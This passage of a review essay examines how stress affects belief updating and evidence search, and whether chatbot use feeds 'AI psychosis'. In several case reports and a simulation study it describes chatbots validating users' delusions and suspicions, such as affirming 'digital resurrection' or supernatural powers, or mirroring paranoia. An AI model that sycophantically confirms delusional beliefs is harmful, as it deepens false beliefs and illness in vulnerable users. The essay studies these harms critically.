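Longer-lasting stress may have a different effect. In *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues (2025) used a similar task with 123 people in France, testing 65 during the pandemic and 58 before or after it. The bias towards good news faded during the pandemic, but this time because people responded less to good news. Their response to bad news didn't change significantly. The pandemic changed much besides stress, and the researchers could not randomly assign people to experience it, but they found the same pattern in 28 people they tested both before and during it.

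### Searching for evidence under threat

Stress could also affect which evidence people look for. In *When freedom of choice leads to bias* (2022), researchers measured how ambitious 763 German-speaking adults were and falsely told a randomly selected group that their scores meant a higher risk of heart disease. Participants then chose eight of 16 search results about ambition and heart disease. Those who had received the warning chose an average of 4.5 reassuring results and 3.5 alarming ones, compared with 3.8 and 4.2 among the others.

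The shift was less than one search result, and the people who made it were looking for comfort more than confirmation. Participants who already thought their risk was high also chose more reassuring results after the warning, although these contradicted both the warning and their own opinion. They didn't rate the reassuring results as better in quality. The shift was larger among people who knew more about finding and judging health information, so such knowledge may not prevent it.

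Confirmation is often comforting, as when a chatbot tells someone they were right in a quarrel. But a sleep doctor who tells Ruth that routers are harmless might calm her down even while contradicting her.

Threats can also make people look for evidence that the threat is real. *Intergenerational Transmission of Anxious Information Processing Biases* describes an experiment in which researchers told parents either threatening or positive things about unfamiliar animals. Parents who heard threatening things were less likely to look for information that might disprove what they had heard, and their children, aged 9 to 12, learned to do the same. The parents may have looked for less reassurance because wrongly trusting a dangerous animal is riskier than wrongly avoiding a harmless one.

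The subject of the threat may explain some of the conflicting results. In five experiments, a threat made people's searches more one-sided when it concerned the decision they had to make next, and less one-sided when it didn't. For example, a reminder of terrorism made searches more one-sided before a decision about terrorism but more balanced before an economic one. The unrelated threats seemed to make people less sure of their decisions. If this is right, an argument at work might make Ruth more willing to hear the case against her theory, while a frightening article about radiation would make her less willing.

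Crisis professionals face threats that directly concern their decisions. In *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management* (2022), Paulus, Fathi and colleagues gave 24 people, 21 of them experienced in crisis work, a fictional epidemic to manage under time pressure. The worst-hit district in one of the three invented countries had 310 cases, but each analyst's file covered only one month there, and one file showed only five. All three teams noticed that their files differed, yet none combined them before deciding where to put treatment centres.

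Afterwards, participants could request any of ten new datasets, half of which supported their choice of priority district. The 17 who answered requested an average of 2.94 supporting datasets and 1.82 opposing ones. Paulus and colleagues attribute the teams' failure to combine their files mainly to time pressure.

Time pressure is a less convincing explanation for the one-sided requests, because no group made the same choices without it. People under no special stress also prefer supporting evidence. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* cites a 2009 review by Hart and colleagues of 91 studies, in which people sought about 1.9 pieces of supporting information for every opposing one. The crisis managers' ratio was 1.6. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that pressure made the managers unusually one-sided.

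### Is contradiction unpleasant?

In 1957 the American psychologist Leon Festinger proposed the theory of cognitive dissonance, the unpleasant state that arises when information conflicts with what a person believes or has chosen. People can reduce it by changing their minds, finding fault with the information, or looking for support elsewhere, so the theory predicts selective exposure.

Selective exposure doesn't prove that anyone feels discomfort. Ruth may choose router videos only because she thinks the people who make them know more. Jiwa, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Hedonism as a motive for information search*, tried to separate pleasure from trust. They had 158 people play lotteries, each with a 50% chance of paying 20 cents. Players never saw whether they had won. They saw how two cartoon "psychics" had done on five earlier lotteries, then chose one to predict the result.

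Players overwhelmingly chose the more accurate psychic. When both were equally accurate, they tended to choose the one that predicted more wins. A statistical model based on accuracy alone best fit 46% of the players, and models in which good news also counted best fit the rest. Players who received more predictions of a win believed they had won more often, and were more confident about it.

In a second experiment, a different group of people didn't rate optimistic psychics as more credible. Jiwa and colleagues conclude that people chose these psychics partly because good news feels good. That is reasonable, but the researchers measured choices and beliefs, not feelings. The players also had no earlier opinion about whether they had won, so the experiment shows a preference for good news, which is not quite the same as a preference for agreement.

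People can favour their own earlier choice even when very little is at stake. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues (2022) showed 28 people two patches of dots and asked which had more. Participants then had four seconds to look at either patch again before giving a final answer. They looked longer at the patch they had chosen, especially when they were confident, and the longer they looked at it, the less likely they were to change their minds. The extra time on one patch didn't help them answer correctly, because the task required comparing both.

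In a second experiment with 18 people, the researchers set the viewing times on some trials, and on most of those they showed one patch for three times as long as the other. When the researchers set the times, extra time on the chosen patch no longer predicted whether people kept their answer. This suggests that one-sided evidence may influence people less when someone else selects it than when they select it themselves, which would fit the small effects of slanted video lists on attitudes. But when people controlled their own viewing, those already inclined to keep their answer may have looked longer at the patch they had chosen, so the looking may have resulted from their decision rather than caused it. Confidence ratings can only partly rule this out.

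Bodily measures could show more directly whether contradiction is stressful. Garrett and colleagues recorded skin conductance while people stared at a cross on a screen, before and after they learned about the speech. Cingl took saliva samples around the interview and the guessing game. These measurements confirm that the stress procedures worked, but they don't show how the body reacts to an opposing view. To test that, researchers would need to record skin conductance or heart rate while people read agreeing and opposing replies on the same subject. The replies would have to be equally polite, because a strong reaction to rudeness could otherwise be mistaken for a reaction to disagreement.

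The chatbot experiments provide only indirect evidence. People enjoyed validation in the political conversations but did not enjoy the extra sycophancy in the thirty-decision experiment, so disagreement may be unpleasant even if extra agreement adds no pleasure. On X, switching the feed algorithm on or off had no significant effect on wellbeing, but the switch changed much more about the feed than the amount of agreement in it.

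### The stress-vulnerability account of psychosis

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, with symptoms such as delusions and hallucinations. In 1977, Joseph Zubin and Bonnie Spring proposed the stress-vulnerability model, which attributes psychosis to a combination of stress and vulnerability. Genes, early trauma or habits of thought make some people more vulnerable, and symptoms appear when stress exceeds what a person can cope with. A month of bad sleep might only make one person irritable but push a more vulnerable person into psychosis.

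Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, apply this model to chatbots. Because a chatbot is available all night, a user may lose sleep, which is a known risk factor for psychosis. A lonely user may come to rely on the chatbot and see less of the people who would question a strange idea. The chatbot may also validate the idea, whereas a therapist treating psychosis would gently help the patient test it. Hudon and Stip present this as a hypothesis and make no causal claims.

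In this account the chatbot adds to stress, whereas in the relief account it soothes. Both can be true if a conversation at two in the morning calms someone but leaves them exhausted the next day.

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) focus on how user and chatbot influence each other. *Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce. They hypothesize that a user's suspicion shapes the chatbot's reply, the reply strengthens the suspicion, and both remain in the conversation and shape what follows. They expect people with psychosis to be at greater risk because these people tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Socially anxious people may prefer a chatbot because it can't reject them, and so lose chances to check their ideas with others.

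They tested part of this hypothesis in 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played an employee with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personalities, from paranoid to inquisitive. Over ten turns, each speaker's paranoia increased the other's. The simulations show that GPT-4o-mini can adopt a user's suspicion, but they don't show how a frightened person would respond, because the model played both parts under instructions.

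*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the comparison with *folie à deux*, in which one person with psychosis passes a delusion to another who doesn't have it, because a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. Dohnány and colleagues had already said they used words such as "belief" for chatbots only as shorthand, so this objection affects the label more than the proposed feedback. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* also points out that nobody knows the diagnosis of most people in the reported cases.

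*Characterizing the spiral* suggests that feeling understood might draw people into a conversation regardless of its content. Validation alone didn't detectably change attitudes in the political experiments, but those participants had one short chat each and weren't seeking help.

### Case reports and hospital records

Clinicians have described several patients whose histories are consistent with the stress-vulnerability account. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports on a woman with no previous psychosis who developed delusions after losing sleep, while taking prescribed stimulants and using a chatbot intensively. According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, ChatGPT warned her that a "full consciousness download" of her brother was impossible, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real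 life".

Her delusions went away after hospital treatment and returned three months later. By then she had stopped her antipsychotic medication and restarted the stimulants, and she was still using chatbots intensively. Any of these could have contributed to the relapse, so the case can't show how much the chatbot mattered.

The order of illness and heavy chatbot use differs from case to case. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who was already finding coded messages in online media when he was referred for treatment. He started spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only later. His illness may have led to the heavy use, which may then have made the illness harder to treat.

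In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Aquilina (2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot in the three months before she was taken to hospital. Its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. The chats came before a week of total insomnia, but she also had a slight fever and periods of confusion, which can be signs of a physical illness.

Stress can also build up for reasons unrelated to chatbots. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* describes a 30-year-old software developer with insomnia, anxiety and paranoid delusions whose first episode followed several stressful events. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* proposes that stress and loneliness lead people to use chatbots for longer, but presents an existing vulnerability as an equally plausible cause of the heavy use.

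Hospital records cover more people but give less detail. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients* is a Danish study that screened the records of nearly 54,000 people with mental illness, a total reported by Fortune. The researchers found notes mentioning chatbots for 126 patients, according to PsyPost, and judged that 38 of them might have come to harm. The most common problem was worsening delusions, in 11 patients.

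Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, said in Aarhus University's *New research* that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness. His caution is sensible, but 38 out of 54,000 is not a rate of harm, because many clinicians never ask about chatbots, and those who do may write about them mainly when something has gone wrong. The notes also can't show how these patients would have fared without a chatbot.

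Research on AI psychosis is still mostly theoretical. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on the topic, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots with simulated users. *The Parallel Consultation*, another review, concludes that the evidence can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

### Does the loop have to spiral?

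Even if stress leads to chatbot use and chatbot use adds to stress, stress need not keep growing. Suppose each extra point of stress leads Ruth to spend another half hour with a chatbot at night, and each half hour cuts her sleep enough to add 0.4 points of stress the next day. One extra point today then adds 0.4 points tomorrow, 0.16 the day after, and so on. The effect dies away, and the total, including the first point, is 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 points. Stress would keep growing only if each point led to more than one point the next day. These numbers are invented, and none of the studies described here measured the real ones.

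Nor did any of these studies vary both stress and how much a feed or chatbot agreed with people. An experiment could do so by assigning people at random to expect a judged speech or an unjudged essay, and then to discuss a belief they hold with an ordinary chatbot or an agreeing one. The table shows three possible results, as invented changes in certainty on a 100-point scale:

| Possible result | Calm, ordinary chatbot | Calm, agreeing chatbot | Stressed, ordinary chatbot | Stressed, agreeing chatbot |
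|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress makes no difference to the effect of agreement | 0 | +3 | +2 | +5 |
| Stress strengthens the effect of agreement | 0 | +3 | +2 | +7 |
| Stress weakens the effect of agreement | 0 | +3 | +2 | +3 |

In the first row, stressed people who talk to an agreeing chatbot become more certain than any other group, but agreement raises certainty by 3 points whether people are stressed or calm. Researchers who studied only stressed users of agreeing chatbots might wrongly conclude that stress had made them more susceptible to agreement.

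In the second row, agreement adds 3 points for calm people and 5 for stressed people. That 2-point gap is half the average effect of agreement and has twice the margin of error, so detecting it takes 16 times as many participants. If 500 people were enough to detect the average effect, testing whether stress changes it would take 8,000. Cingl's procedure handled 14 people per session, so an experiment of this size would probably need a milder stressor that works online.

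The researchers could test whether stressed people seek out agreement by letting participants choose between the two chatbots for a second conversation. Testing the whole loop would take several weeks of daily reports on stress, sleep and chatbot use, with the chatbot's agreeableness assigned at random. For ethical reasons, they would have to exclude people at risk of psychosis, although the clinical hypotheses are mainly about this group.
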